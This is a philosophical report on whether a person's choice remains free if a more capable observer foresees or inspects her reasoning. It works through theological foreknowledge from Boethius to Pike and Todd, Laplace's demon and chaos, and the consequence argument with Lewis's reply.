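# Whether an agent can be perfectly observed by a more capable mind and still be an agent

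## The question and its terms

Since late antiquity, philosophers have asked whether people still choose freely if someone else already knows what they will choose. The question began in theology, with a god who knows the future. Later versions replaced the god with an all-calculating demon, a neuroscientist with a scanner, or a predicting machine, and in some the observer sees the person's reasoning as well as the choice. In this report, "reader" means any such observer.

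Ada has two job offers, A and B, and must accept one by 5 p.m. She has spent the day comparing them, talking to friends and imagining the life that would follow from each. At half past four she leans towards B, settles on A for a few minutes to see how that feels, and then goes back to B. Just before five she declines A and accepts B. Nahmias, in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, describes a decision of this kind as one paradigm of free and responsible agency. Suppose that by noon, without Ada's knowledge, a more capable mind had seen everything in her mind, worked out that her reasoning would lead to B, and sealed a card with "B" written on it in an envelope. What, if anything, has she lost?

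She may have lost nothing, since her afternoon went exactly as it would have gone without the envelope. But if her choice was already on a card at noon, the five hours of agonising seem like a formality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* begins from this worry that if somebody knew beforehand what you would choose, your deliberating seems futile and your free will an illusion.

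The case combines foresight, inspection and power, each of which can occur without the others. Foresight means only that the reader knows which job Ada will take, which does not require looking inside her head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of a wife who knows today that her husband will choose tea over coffee tomorrow, presumably because she has seen him make that choice many times. A friend who knew Ada well could correctly predict that she will take B in the same way.

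Inspection means that the reader sees Ada's reasoning itself, including parts of it that Ada does not see. Nahmias imagines someone who chooses a job, then watches a film of his own brain and finds influences he had missed, such as guilt at the thought of moving away from his mother. The film might also show that the framing of the salary offer influenced him more than any of his reasons did. Ada's reader watches such a film as the events happen. But inspection need not bring foresight, because if some last step in Ada's brain is a matter of chance, the reader could follow everything up to that step and still not know what comes next.

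Power is the reader's ability to act on what it sees. Many people, such as her landlord, have power over Ada without any insight into her. The reader's power is different because the reader would know which remark would influence her and when to make it.

What the reader does with the envelope also matters. A silent reader leaves it sealed, and nothing in Ada's day changes. A reader that tells her opens it at three o'clock, giving Ada a new fact to reason with. The forecast may irritate her into taking A, or it may settle her nerves. A reader that plans to tell her therefore has a harder prediction to make than a silent one, because it must foresee what she will do after hearing the forecast. A reader that interferes changes the outcome or the thinking behind it, perhaps by planting a doubt about A when she is most open to doubt. A fourth reader would interfere if Ada were heading for A,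 but does nothing because she is not. It causes no more than the silent reader does, although it has the power to change what she does.

### What Ada might lose

"Still an agent" can mean several things, and an observer might take away some of them and leave the rest.

Agency is the most basic term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard conception, acting is fundamentally doing things intentionally, which is closely tied to doing them for reasons. Ada declines A because she wants harder work and believes that B will provide it. She also does things unintentionally. If her call to B disappoints a runner-up she has never heard of, disappointing him is still something she does.

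The standard theory of action adds that Ada's desires, beliefs and intentions must cause what she does, and must cause it in the right way. Suppose her wish to be rid of A makes her hand shake, and the shaking sends a half-finished refusal she had not yet decided to send. Her wish caused the message to be sent, but she did not refuse. Other philosophers reject this theory and hold that agency is a power to start an action, and that this power cannot be fully described by listing mental causes. On either view, deliberation, or weighing reasons to settle what to do, is one of the things Ada does as an agent.

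Autonomy is more demanding. It is self-government, which Stoljar (2024) explains in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Someone can act without governing herself, as in the standard examples of addiction and brainwashing. Philosophers dispute why those influences take away a person's autonomy when others, such as a good teacher's, do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts their answers into four overlapping groups. The differences show up if we change Ada's history so that she prefers B because her schooling drilled into her that only B's profession is respectable and left her unable to question the idea.

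A coherentist asks whether the motive fits Ada's own point of view, for instance whether she wants to be the sort of person whom this desire moves. If it fits, she governs herself, wherever the desire came from. Reasons-responsiveness theorists ask whether the process behind her choice would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against B. A related group asks whether she can examine her motives and revise them in light of her other beliefs and desires. Her schooling destroyed that capacity where B is concerned, so they would say that her teachers govern her here. An incompatibilist about autonomy thinks that people do not govern themselves whenever events beyond their control determine their motives, and that Ada's schooling is just a vivid example. All four can accept that Ada acted, since she weighed the offers, had a reason and made the choice.

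Free will is the control over one's choices that moral responsibility is usually thought to need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), people who say that a choice was "up to" Ada commonly mean that she was able to choose otherwise, that she was the source of the choice, or both. Philosophers disagree about which of these free will requires, and about what it means to be able to choose otherwise, or to have alternative possibilities. The reader's card makes a difference to the second disagreement.

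On the simple conditional analysis, Ada was able to take A if she would have taken it had she chosen A. She clearly would have, since the offer was open until five and her telephone worked. But the analysis also counts people as able to do things they clearly cannot do. For example, a man's agoraphobia might prevent him from even choosing to go outside. It may still be true that he would have gone out if he had chosen to, so the analysis counts him as able to go.

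The categorical analysis is stricter, requiring that Ada could have chosen A with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was. That includes everything the reader saw, so if those facts and the laws of nature guaranteed B, she lacked this ability. Critics think the analysis is too strict to capture the ability that matters for free will.

In most of this debate, moral responsibility means accountability, or deserving praise or blame for what one has done. The desert is meant to be basic, in that a person deserves blame simply for having done that kind of thing, regardless of any good that blaming her might do. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) describes free will as the metaphysical requirement on such responsibility and also notes requirements of knowledge. If B turns out to be a front for fraud and Ada had no way of finding out, she may have joined it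 freely and still not deserve blame for joining.

A person can also act freely without being responsible when nothing is at stake. *The Relationship between Moral Responsibility and Freedom* gives the example of Lauren, who freely changes into more comfortable shoes at the office and does nothing to praise or blame. Ada's choice between two honest jobs may be similar. A test of whether the reader has taken away her responsibility therefore needs a choice with some moral weight, perhaps one where she had promised A that she would accept.

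The other combinations are possible too, or at least have had defenders. A person who cannot tell right from wrong might govern herself perfectly well and yet not be to blame for the wrong she does. Spinoza, in his *Ethics* of 1677, denied that anyone has free will but held that people have a kind of self-determination to the degree that true ideas about reality determine their emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will cites Harry Frankfurt and Eleonore Stump as philosophers who might reject the claim that responsibility needs free will. So even if the reader's foresight takes away Ada's free will, it does not follow that she decided nothing, or that the values she acted on were not hers.

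### Determinism, prediction and foreknowledge

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* warns against confusing it with fate or predictability. If Ada were fated to work at B, she would end up there whatever she did, even if she accepted A. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, she ends up at B through her afternoon's thinking, and she might well have ended up at A if her thinking had gone differently. In that world, though, it would have gone differently only if something earlier, or the laws themselves, had been different. Predictability concerns what an observer can work out, and observers have limits that the laws of nature do not have.

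That is why a determined event may be unpredictable. In a chaotic system a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one later, so an observer whose measurements are slightly inaccurate cannot forecast the system for long, even if its laws leave nothing to chance. An event can also be predictable without being determined. Ada's friends can be nearly certain that she would refuse a third offer at half her present pay, even if there is some chance in the workings of her brain. Nor does foreseeing an event cause it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article mentions a solar eclipse that astronomers have predicted for 30 April 2060, which will be total in parts of Turkey and Libya. Their prediction has no effect on the Moon, and Ada's card likewise has no effect on her choice. The reader wrote "B" because of how she reasons, and if someone burned the envelope at one o'clock she would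 still telephone B at five. (If the reader tells her what is on the card, that can become a cause.) So foresight does not push Ada towards B. Someone could still argue that it leaves her no alternative, since that argument does not require that anything push her.

The strength of such an argument depends on what kind of foreknowledge the reader has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) uses the first day of a university term to explain ordinary foreknowledge. A lecturer who has good evidence that classes begin on a certain date, and turns out to be right, knew it in advance, even though events could have proved her wrong. An infallible believer, by contrast, cannot hold a false belief. The correct card in Ada's envelope shows only that the reader made no mistake this time. The theological argument against free will depends on the further supposition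 that the one who foreknows could not have been mistaken.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Some incompatibilists, the libertarians, hold that people have free will and infer that determinism is false, while others conclude that nobody has it. Philosophers use the same two terms about infallible foreknowledge, and a person can be a compatibilist about foreknowledge and an incompatibilist about determinism. Much of the literature on divine foreknowledge comes from people who think that determinism would destroy free will and hope to show that God's knowing the future would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article also distinguishes arguments against free will by their premises. One can try to show that Ada is powerless to avoid B from the mere fact that "Ada will take B" was already true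 at noon, from the fact that somebody knew it at noon, or from the fact that causes already in place were going to produce it. A reply that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the others.

The arguments about perfect observation raise quite different problems. In the theological argument, God's infallible belief about Ada's choice is already in the past, so she has no alternative to B. Boethius answered it by placing God outside time. Laplace imagined an intelligence that could compute the whole future from the present, and there the suspected threat is the physical laws that would make the computation possible, rather than the reader. Some philosophers have argued instead that no predictor who is part of the world could be perfect. Others say that Ada cannot deliberate about a choice once she knows how it will come out. A reader who stands by, ready to step in, seems to remove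 her alternatives without affecting her reasoning. If the reader has already rewarded or penalised her according to its forecast, two sensible rules of choice seem to conflict. Writers on privacy find the harm in the inspection itself, whether or not anybody predicts or interferes. A more radical worry is that a reader who could follow every particle in Ada's body would have no use for her beliefs and desires, and so would find no agent there. Some who draw on brain science claim that her conscious reasoning comes too late to make the decision, or plays no part in it.

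## Infallible foreknowledge, from Boethius to the present

Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison in the mid-520s. He had been one of the highest officials of Theoderic, the Gothic king of Italy, but he soon fell out with others at court and was charged with treason and magic. He was executed, probably in 526 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anicius Manlius Severinus Boethius*. The book is an imagined conversation between the prisoner and a lady who personifies Philosophy. In the last part, they discuss how people could act freely if God already knows everything they will do.

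According to the outline in the Standard Ebooks edition, Boethius answers that God's foreseeing is really seeing. God sees past and future together in an eternal present, and seeing a thing happen does not make it necessary. Boethius also distinguished absolute necessity from necessity conditional on knowledge. If a neighbour sees Ada walking to the telephone, she must be walking to it, since nobody can see what is not happening, but nothing forced her to walk there. For Boethius, what God foresees is necessary only in this conditional sense.

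The distinction defeats a crude argument that many people find convincing at first. The argument is that what is known must happen, the reader knows that Ada will take B, and so she must take B. Let K stand for "the reader knows that Ada will take B" and T for "Ada takes B", and let □ mean "necessarily". The first premise could mean □(K → T), which is true because nobody can know a falsehood, but it does not follow that T is necessary. It could instead mean K → □T, which does yield that conclusion, but only someone who is already a fatalist has reason to believe it. David Hunt (1998), in *What Is the Problem of Theological Fatalism?*, finds the same confusion in an older argument that moves from the truth of "Ada will take B" to its necessity.

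### Pike's argument

Nelson Pike revived the problem in 1965 in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*. He admitted that it "seems intuitively false" that God's knowledge could make human action involuntary, but argued that Boethius was right that this follows from some ordinary assumptions about God and knowledge.

In Nelson Pike's example, Jones mows his lawn on a Saturday. God exists at all times and cannot be mistaken, so God believed eighty years earlier that Jones would mow. If Jones was able not to mow, then he was able to make God's belief false, to bring it about that God had not held that belief, or to bring it about that God had not existed eighty years earlier. The first is impossible because God is infallible, and either of the others would give Jones power over what happened before he was born.

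Philosophers now usually state the argument in smaller steps. Here is the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on foreknowledge, adapted to Ada and an infallible reader:

1. At noon the infallible reader believed that Ada would take B.
2. Nobody can do anything now about what has already happened.
3. So at five o'clock nobody can do anything about the reader's having believed at noon that Ada would take B.
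4. Necessarily, if the reader believed that Ada would take B, she takes B. (This is what "infallible" means.)
5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact could not possibly hold without another, then nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
6. So nobody can do anything about Ada's taking B.
7. So Ada cannot do otherwise than take B.
8. A person who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.
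9. So Ada does not freely take B.

The crude argument tried to infer that a choice is necessary from a necessary connection alone. This one also relies on the fixity of the past, in step 2. Here Np means "p is true, and nobody can now do anything about it". The fixity of the past gives Np, and step 5 allows the inference from Np and □(p → q) to Nq.

Pendergraft, in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, explains how Pike answered the charge, inspired by Leibniz, that he had committed the old fallacy anyway. Pike does not conclude that the act is logically necessary. It is contingent that Ada takes B, that the reader believed she would, and even that she could not do otherwise. The reader could have believed at noon that she would take A. But by five that possibility no longer helps her, just as it doesn't help, once milk has been spilled, that nobody had to spill it.

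Philosophers generally agree that an argument of roughly this form is valid, so anyone who wants to keep both the infallible reader and Ada's freedom must reject step 1, 2, 5 or 8. Step 5 has had the fewest critics. Philosophers have found counterexamples to a similar rule with a weaker link between the two facts, but apparently none to the rule in step 5, where the link is strictly necessary. Fabio Lampert argued in 2025 that this rule can also be used to derive fatalism from God's knowledge of certain contingent truths that anyone can know by reflection alone. He considers that result absurd and therefore suspects the rule.

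Some philosophers reject step 1 because they think that at noon there is not yet any truth about an undetermined choice for the reader to believe. Aristotle, on one common interpretation, thought this about a sea battle tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* objects that we do not treat predictions this way. If someone said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the 1973 Grand National, we think he was right when he said it, although nothing had made the victory inevitable. The view also may not defeat the argument, because if the reader believes at noon that Ada will take B, and its beliefs can neither be false nor become false, the remaining steps still work with small changes. A defender of the view can reply that an infallible reader would have no belief about an open choice, but then the reader no longer foresees everything Ada will do.

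### A knower outside time

Boethius rejected step 1 for a different reason. He held that God's beliefs do not occur at noon or at any other time, so none of them belong to the past. Thomas Aquinas adopted this reply in the thirteenth century and compared God to the centre of a circle, which is present to every point on the circumference.

Pike thought that this would remove the problem but had unacceptable consequences. A timeless being could not anticipate anything or form an intention, because both require a position in time, and it could not deliberate, because deliberating takes time. It is difficult to see such a being as a person, or to see how it could create or sustain a world. Pendergraft recounts that Pike compared the idea of God sustaining the world without motion or time to saying that Gabriel blows his horn while holding his breath.

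Others doubt that timelessness helps even if it makes sense. Linda Zagzebski pointed out that eternity seems to be as far out of our reach as the past, so one can rebuild the argument with "God timelessly knows" in place of "God believed", though she conceded that people have weaker intuitions about eternity than about yesterday. Peter van Inwagen's objection does not rely on intuitions about eternity. He imagined that a timeless God brings into existence a stone slab with a correct prophecy carved on it. The slab is in time even if God is not, so the argument can start from the slab. Similarly, if a timeless God had arranged at noon for a card with "B" on it to be in Ada's envelope, the card would be there all afternoon and could not be wrong, and the argument could start from the card.

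### Beliefs that are partly about the future

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham restricted step 2. Some statements are worded as if they were about the past, but their truth depends partly on the future. One example is "At noon Ada was five hours away from accepting B." If she takes A instead, the statement was never true, so she hasn't changed the past. Philosophers call such facts soft. A hard fact is wholly about the past, such as the fact that Ada drank a coffee at noon.

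Marilyn Adams revived Ockham's reply in 1967 and classified God's past beliefs as soft facts because they entail facts about the future. But her test turned out to make every fact soft. For example, the fact that Jack was sitting yesterday entails that he will not sit for the first time tomorrow. In the 1980s philosophers published one refined definition after another, and critics complained that the definitions no longer captured the simple idea behind them.

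A simpler difficulty is that a belief also looks like a completed event. Hunt imagines a cosmic scribe who keeps a book of hard facts and records in it that someone now believes the world will end in ten years. It would be very odd if she had to cross out the entry on noticing that the belief was infallible. John Martin Fischer argued in 1983 that Ockham's followers can call God's belief soft only if the same state of God's mind would count as this belief if the person acts one way, and as a different belief or none if the person acts another way. That is hard to accept about a reader who has formed a definite opinion and written it down. Michael Nelson offered a new defence of Ockham in 2024. He separates the content of God's belief, which would be in God's mind however Ada chose, from God's affirming that content, and argues that only the affirming depends on her choice. But whether God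 affirmed something at noon also looks like a hard fact, unless its dependence on Ada's choice is enough to make it soft.

### Beliefs that depend on the act

A growing number of philosophers think it does. The idea goes back to Origen, a third-century Christian theologian, who wrote that God knows an event beforehand because it is going to happen, rather than the event happening because God knows it. Trenton Merricks took up this idea in 2009. Philip Swenson and Andrew Law have since proposed that the only part of the past Ada can do nothing about is the part that does not depend on what she does now. That part includes her noon coffee but not an infallible God's belief about her choice.

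On this proposal Ada can take A, and if she did, God would have believed at noon that she would. She would not be changing the past, because God's belief at noon would have been different all along. Her choice has to explain God's belief. It is not enough that the belief would have been different if the choice had been, because it is also true that if God had believed she would take A, she would have taken A.

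Cyr, in *Atemporalism and Dependence*, argues that the reply from timelessness also needs the idea of dependence. Suppose that God timelessly decrees that Jones will mow his lawn. The decree, like a timeless belief, is not in the past, yet Jones cannot avoid mowing. So a divine state can take away freedom even if it is outside time. If timeless knowledge leaves Jones free, that is because God has it as a result of Jones's mowing, much as a passer-by knows that he is mowing because she sees him do it. On Cyr's view, then, the replies from timelessness and dependence are fundamentally the same, and an objection to either can be used against the other. Boethius compared foreknowledge with seeing, which suggests that he was already relying on dependence. Timelessness may still give the reply one advantage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article notes, because its defenders do not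 have to claim that part of the past is still up to us.

Patrick Todd showed in 2013 how much people must accept if they hold the version without timelessness. Suppose Ada has promised A that she will accept. God knows at noon that she will break the promise at five, and punishes her for it immediately. The punishment depends on her later breaking the promise, in the same way that God's belief does. But once she has been punished, it seems too late for her to make it the case that she never was. If so, it seems too late for her to keep the promise.

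Swenson and Law answer with stories of time travel, in which some past facts depend on later choices and people may feel less sure that the past is closed. In one, a bank teller's alarm sends its signal backwards in time, so the police are already driving to the bank before she presses the button. She can still decide not to press it, apparently, only if the system has malfunctioned and something else summoned the police, and an infallible God's beliefs cannot malfunction. The two sides have different intuitions about the past, and neither has found an argument that persuades the other. Still, the punishment case is harder for the defenders of dependence, who have to say that Ada could still make it true that she never felt a pain she has already felt.

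### Freedom without alternatives

One can also grant everything up to step 7 and reject step 8. On Hunt's interpretation this was Augustine's solution, more than a century before Boethius. God's belief leaves Ada no alternative, but it plays no more part in her choice than the sealed card does. (Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 from a different case, in which someone stands ready to interfere and never needs to, that a person can be responsible without alternatives.)

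Hunt later turned this into a dilemma for the fatalist. Either the argument fails before step 7 and proves nothing, or it shows that Ada has no alternative because of a belief that contributes nothing to her choice. In the second case she is a counterexample to step 8, since she acts on her own despite having no alternative. The fatalist can reply that the link between freedom and alternatives is too central to moral thinking to give up over such an exotic case. That reply seems a little weak, because the exotic case is what is in dispute.

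Todd raises a better objection. Hunt finds it preposterous that somebody else's knowledge could remove a person's responsibility, but he accepts that it can remove her ability to do otherwise. If knowledge that causes nothing can remove that ability, it is unclear why it could not also remove her responsibility. Todd's own position starts from the question of what stops Ada from taking A.

### Whether foreknowledge requires determinism

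William Lane Craig has long argued that nothing could stop Ada from doing otherwise. On his view, if no cause made her take B, the claim that she had to take it is unintelligible, and the fatalist's argument must contain a mistake even if nobody can find it. Todd, in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, accepts the principle behind this. Nothing can make a person unable to perform a basic action, such as deciding or trying, unless it at least partly causes what she does, or might do so if she were about to do something else. Chains prevent a man from standing up by exerting a force on him. It explains little to say that they prevent it because they would have to be absent if he stood. Yet the standard account of how God's belief prevents an act is of this kind, namely that the belief would have had to be different if the act were performed.

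According to Todd, these three claims cannot all be true:

- The foreknowledge argument succeeds in showing that Ada could not do otherwise.
- An infallible being could foreknow a choice that no prior causes determine.
- Only something at least broadly causal can take away a person's ability to do otherwise.

Pike, Fischer and Hunt accept the argument and allow foreknowledge of undetermined choices, so they are committed to constraints that are not causal. Craig and T. Ryan Byerly also allow such foreknowledge but hold that all constraints are causal, so they conclude that the argument fails. Todd accepts both the argument and the causal principle, and concludes that nobody could infallibly foreknow an undetermined choice. On his view, if the reader infallibly knew at noon that Ada would take B, then something at noon or earlier must already have determined that she would, and her choice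 and the reader's belief are both effects of it. The belief is evidence that she lacked an alternative but does not cause her to lack one, just as a textbook is good evidence of hydrogen's atomic number but does not affect it.

Fischer and Ryan Wasserman replied in 2025, drawing on Carl Ginet's idea that freedom is the freedom to add to the given past. If so, it is unclear why only causes could limit freedom. Once the infallible belief is in place at noon, no possible continuation of the day includes Ada accepting A, whether or not any force holds her back. Todd would presumably say that this restates the argument without explaining what stops her, as he said of Fischer's earlier work. He would be right that they identify no obstacle. But it is not obvious that an inability always needs one, and his objection depends heavily on his causal principle.

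He also has to deny that God might know undetermined choices in some way we cannot imagine. Alvin Plantinga holds that God knows things without any method and, being essentially omniscient, simply knows whatever is true. Todd says he cannot see that this is impossible, but he does not grant that it is possible either.

### A reader who is not a god

Much of this debate concerns features that only God might have. If God is outside time, or has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, then God's knowledge may not threaten Ada's freedom. Hunt argues that such replies do not solve the deeper puzzle, because it requires only an infallible believer in time, not God. It is surprising that any third party's knowledge could affect whether she acts freely. In later work he called this believer "Gud". If the noon reader is Gud, the nine steps apply to Ada unchanged. To save her freedom, one must show that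 Gud's belief is soft, that what depends on her choice is still open, or that she can be free with no alternative, or find a fault in step 5.

Now suppose that the reader has made ten thousand forecasts and has never been wrong, but could be. Step 4 is false of this reader. Its belief at noon that Ada would take B, even together with its perfect record, does not entail that she takes B. She may be able to accept A, and if she did, the card would be wrong and the reader would have made its first mistake. Pike made this point with the example of Smith, who correctly believes that Jones will act in a certain way. According to Pendergraft, Smith's being right shows that Jones will not exercise his ability to do otherwise, whereas God's belief means that nobody could exercise that ability, and an ability that nobody could exercise hardly seems to be an ability.

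So a reader that is merely always right does not support an argument from the past like Pike's. But ten thousand correct forecasts would be very unlikely if the choices had been as open as a coin toss, so Ada has some reason to suspect that her state of mind at noon largely settles what she will do at five. This does not show that she has no alternative, because choices that were each 99.9999 per cent likely would give the reader almost exactly the same record as determined ones.

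Hunt has a case that complicates the division between infallible and merely accurate readers. A traveller watches Ada accept B, goes back in time, and knows at noon what she will do. He could misremember, so he is not infallible, but it would be odd if her freedom depended on how good his memory is. He seems to raise the same puzzle as Gud, probably because his knowledge comes from the choice itself and so, like God's knowledge in Boethius's account, is a kind of seeing.

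A scientist or a machine has no such access. It must work out at noon, from the current state of Ada's mind, what she will do at five. The reader believes that she will take B because of her state at noon, which also leads to her choice, and not because she takes B. Origen's "because" therefore no longer holds, and neither the reply from dependence nor Boethius's comparison with seeing protects her against this reader.

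Ada may not need protecting from the reader. If her state at noon leaves even a small chance that she will take A, a reader that relies only on that state can be wrong about her, however capable it is, and step 4 fails. If that state and the laws of nature leave no chance of A, the reader can be infallible about her. But then we can replace the reader's belief in step 1 with "Ada's brain was in this state at noon", use the laws to get from her brain state to her choice, and reach the same conclusion without any reader.

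## Laplace's intelligence and determinism, from 1814

Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) contains the best-known example of a mind that works out the future from the present state of the world. The book grew out of a lecture that the French mathematician and astronomer gave in 1795. Near the beginning, he imagines an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it, and can analyse all these data. One formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes."

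Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon. The idea predates Laplace. In *Laplace's Demon* (Bayesian Spectacles), Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes Cicero, who wrote in 44 BC that a mortal who could see how all causes are connected would know everything that will happen.

Laplace wanted to explain what probabilities are in a world where nothing happens by chance. Suppose that one of three urns holds only black balls, the other two hold only white ones, and someone is about to draw from the third urn. If you know nothing more, the probability of a black ball is one third. It rises to one half if you learn that the first urn holds white balls, and to certainty if you learn that the second does too. The probability changes although the urns don't, because for Laplace it depends partly on what we know and partly on what we don't. The intelligence would therefore have no use for it. Astronomers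 came closest to such knowledge. Clairaut had calculated that Halley's comet would pass the Sun around the beginning of April 1759, and it passed close enough to that date that Laplace considered the prediction verified. He thought that a molecule of air follows its path just as strictly as a planet does, and that only our ignorance makes the two seem different.

Laplace applied determinism to human choices too. Even "the freest will", he wrote, cannot act without a motive that determines it. If someone acted in one situation and not in another exactly like it, the choice would be an effect without a cause. Laplace calls the belief that a choice can determine itself without motives an illusion. This is a narrower claim than the one Wagenmakers takes from it, that free will is an illusion. Ada has motives for taking B, and nothing Laplace writes in the passage rules out that she decides to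 take it.

Laplace's argument for determinism is weaker than its fame suggests. He relied on the principle that nothing happens without a cause that produces it, but a cause might produce an effect without guaranteeing it. He also could not have proved that the equations of mechanics always allow just one future, because mathematicians had not yet worked out the conditions under which they do. In 1806 his former student Poisson had discussed an equation that allowed a body at rest either to stay still or to start moving at any moment.

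### What the intelligence needs, and why chaos does not stop it

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, list three things that the demon must have. It must know the true law by which the system changes, it must know the system's exact state at the start, and it must be able to calculate any later state as fast as it likes. To predict Ada's choice at noon, it would need all this for her brain and also for anything that could reach her by five, such as a friend who is about to ring her. (Laplace's intelligence seems to look on from outside, and a predictor that is itself part of the world has further limits.)

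People often say that chaos theory refuted Laplace. A simple example shows why it did not. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1−x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then about 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. Frigg and colleagues use the rule as a model of fish in a pond, where x is the population as a fraction of the most the pond could hold, and each step is a week. To see how quickly small errors grow, write x as sin²(πy). Then

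4x(1−x) = 4 sin²(πy) cos²(πy) = sin²(2πy).

So each step doubles y, along with any error in y. Errors in x grow at roughly the same rate. An error of one part in ten million becomes about one part in ten thousand after ten steps and about one part in ten after twenty. After about 23 steps, it is nearly as large as the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is useless. Measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

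A perfect reader starts with no error for chaos to double, so it can forecast the thousandth step as exactly as the first. Chaos in Ada's brain would therefore keep a neuroscientist with an excellent scanner, but not Laplace's intelligence, from predicting it far ahead.

For an imperfect reader, a slightly wrong theory may be a worse problem than chaos. Frigg and colleagues imagine two apprentices to the demon who forecast a fish population. The first knows the true law but has imprecise measurements, so she cannot predict the exact number of fish, but she can still give sound probabilities. The second has imprecise measurements and a slightly wrong law, which is never off by more than 0.005 in a single step. Frigg and colleagues ran both laws on the same 1,024 starting points. The two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but not at all after eight, when the second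 apprentice gave high probabilities to things that did not happen. A reader with a very good but slightly wrong theory of Ada's mind could be confidently mistaken about her in the same way.

Chaos can also be turned into an objection to determinism itself. If y is written in binary, each step deletes the first digit, so a forecast of the thousandth step depends on digits from about the thousandth onwards. A reader would need infinitely many digits to forecast every step. The physicist Nicolas Gisin and others have proposed that these digits do not all exist, since a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018) describes an indeterministic version of classical mechanics built on this idea, with the same predictive power as the standard version. This alternative is coherent, but because the two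 versions predict equally well, its success in prediction gives us no reason to prefer it. In such a world, Laplace's intelligence would fail because the future it was trying to calculate was not yet settled.

Quantum mechanics gives a more familiar reason to doubt determinism, although physicists disagree about whether its randomness is fundamental. Randomness would not obviously help Ada. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) quotes Sam Harris asking how a second cup of coffee could be a free choice if a random release of neurotransmitters caused it. But suppose that determinism is true and the reader can calculate everything Ada will do.

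### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1975, and at greater length in a 1983 book, that nobody in such a world could ever do otherwise. Philosophers call this the consequence argument, because our acts would then be consequences of the laws of nature and the distant past. Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before Ada was born, L be all the laws of nature, and T be the statement "Ada takes B". As before, Np means that p is true and nobody can do anything about it.

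1. □((H and L) → T). This follows from determinism.
2. So □(H → (L → T)), which is the same claim rearranged.
3. So N(H → (L → T)), because nobody can do anything about a necessary truth.
4. NH. Nobody can do anything about how the world was before Ada was born.
5. So N(L → T).
6. NL. Nobody can do anything about the laws of nature.
7. So NT. Nobody can do anything about Ada's taking B.

Steps 5 and 7 use the rule that Np and N(p → q) together give Nq. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. Ada has a coin in her pocket and does not toss it, so it lands neither heads nor tails. Nobody can ensure that it lands heads, or ensure that it lands tails. Van Inwagen's principles then imply that nobody can do anything about the coin landing neither way, but Ada can do something about it by tossing the coin.

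We can easily repair the argument by treating the past and the laws as a single fact that nobody can do anything about, as Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield suggested in 1998. N(H and L) and step 1 then give NT directly, by the same rule that Pike's argument uses to get from God's belief to Jones's mowing. The new argument is stronger than Pike's in one respect, because a follower of Ockham can say that God's belief is partly about the future, but can't easily say this about the positions of particles before Ada was born.

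David Lewis accepted that if Ada took A, the past or the laws would have to be different, but he denied that this makes her unable to take it. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), he imagined an opponent asking whether he can also bend spoons, if he can break the laws of nature just by raising his hand. Uzquiano quotes this reaction in course notes of the same title.

Lewis answered by distinguishing two claims. The strong claim is that Ada can do something that would itself violate a law of nature or cause a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light. Lewis agreed that nobody can do such a thing. The weak claim, which he accepted, is that she can do something such that, if she did it, some law would have been broken. He thought that if Ada had taken A, the past would have been the same until shortly before five. Then a tiny event contrary to our laws would have happened,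 perhaps the firing of a neuron that in fact did not fire, and she would have telephoned A in the ordinary way. Her call would not have violated a law, and it would have come too late to cause the violation.

On Lewis's view, if Ada had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until just before five. The envelope would still have held a card marked "B", and the reader would have been wrong. A reader that calculates is infallible only as long as the laws hold, so Ada is able to do something that would have made the reader mistaken, although she never will. This is impossible with Pike's God, who could not have been mistaken under any laws.

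Lewis has to reject a plausible-sounding principle about ability. As Pruss (2010) states it in *Lewis on what we can do*, if I can do one thing, and a second thing would be the case if I did, then I can make the second thing happen. The principle is too strong as stated, since Ada can be in the square at noon, and the church bell would ring if she were there, but she cannot make it ring. However, the bell will ring whether or not she goes, while the laws would be broken only if she took A. An incompatibilist can reasonably ask why that difference does not matter.

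Another difficulty comes from Lewis's own theory of laws, on which laws summarise what happens in the world and do not force anything to happen. Beebee (2000) defended this kind of theory by denying that the concept of a law requires laws to govern. But Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, argues that someone who holds Lewis's theory cannot rule out that we are able to perform miracles. To rule this out, she proposes a broadly conditional account of abilities, in the same family as the simple conditional analysis. *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism* similarly relies on the compatibilist's analysis of ability to explain much of why people cannot do certain things. Incompatibilists tend to reject such analyses, and the case of the man with agoraphobia shows that the simplest one is false.

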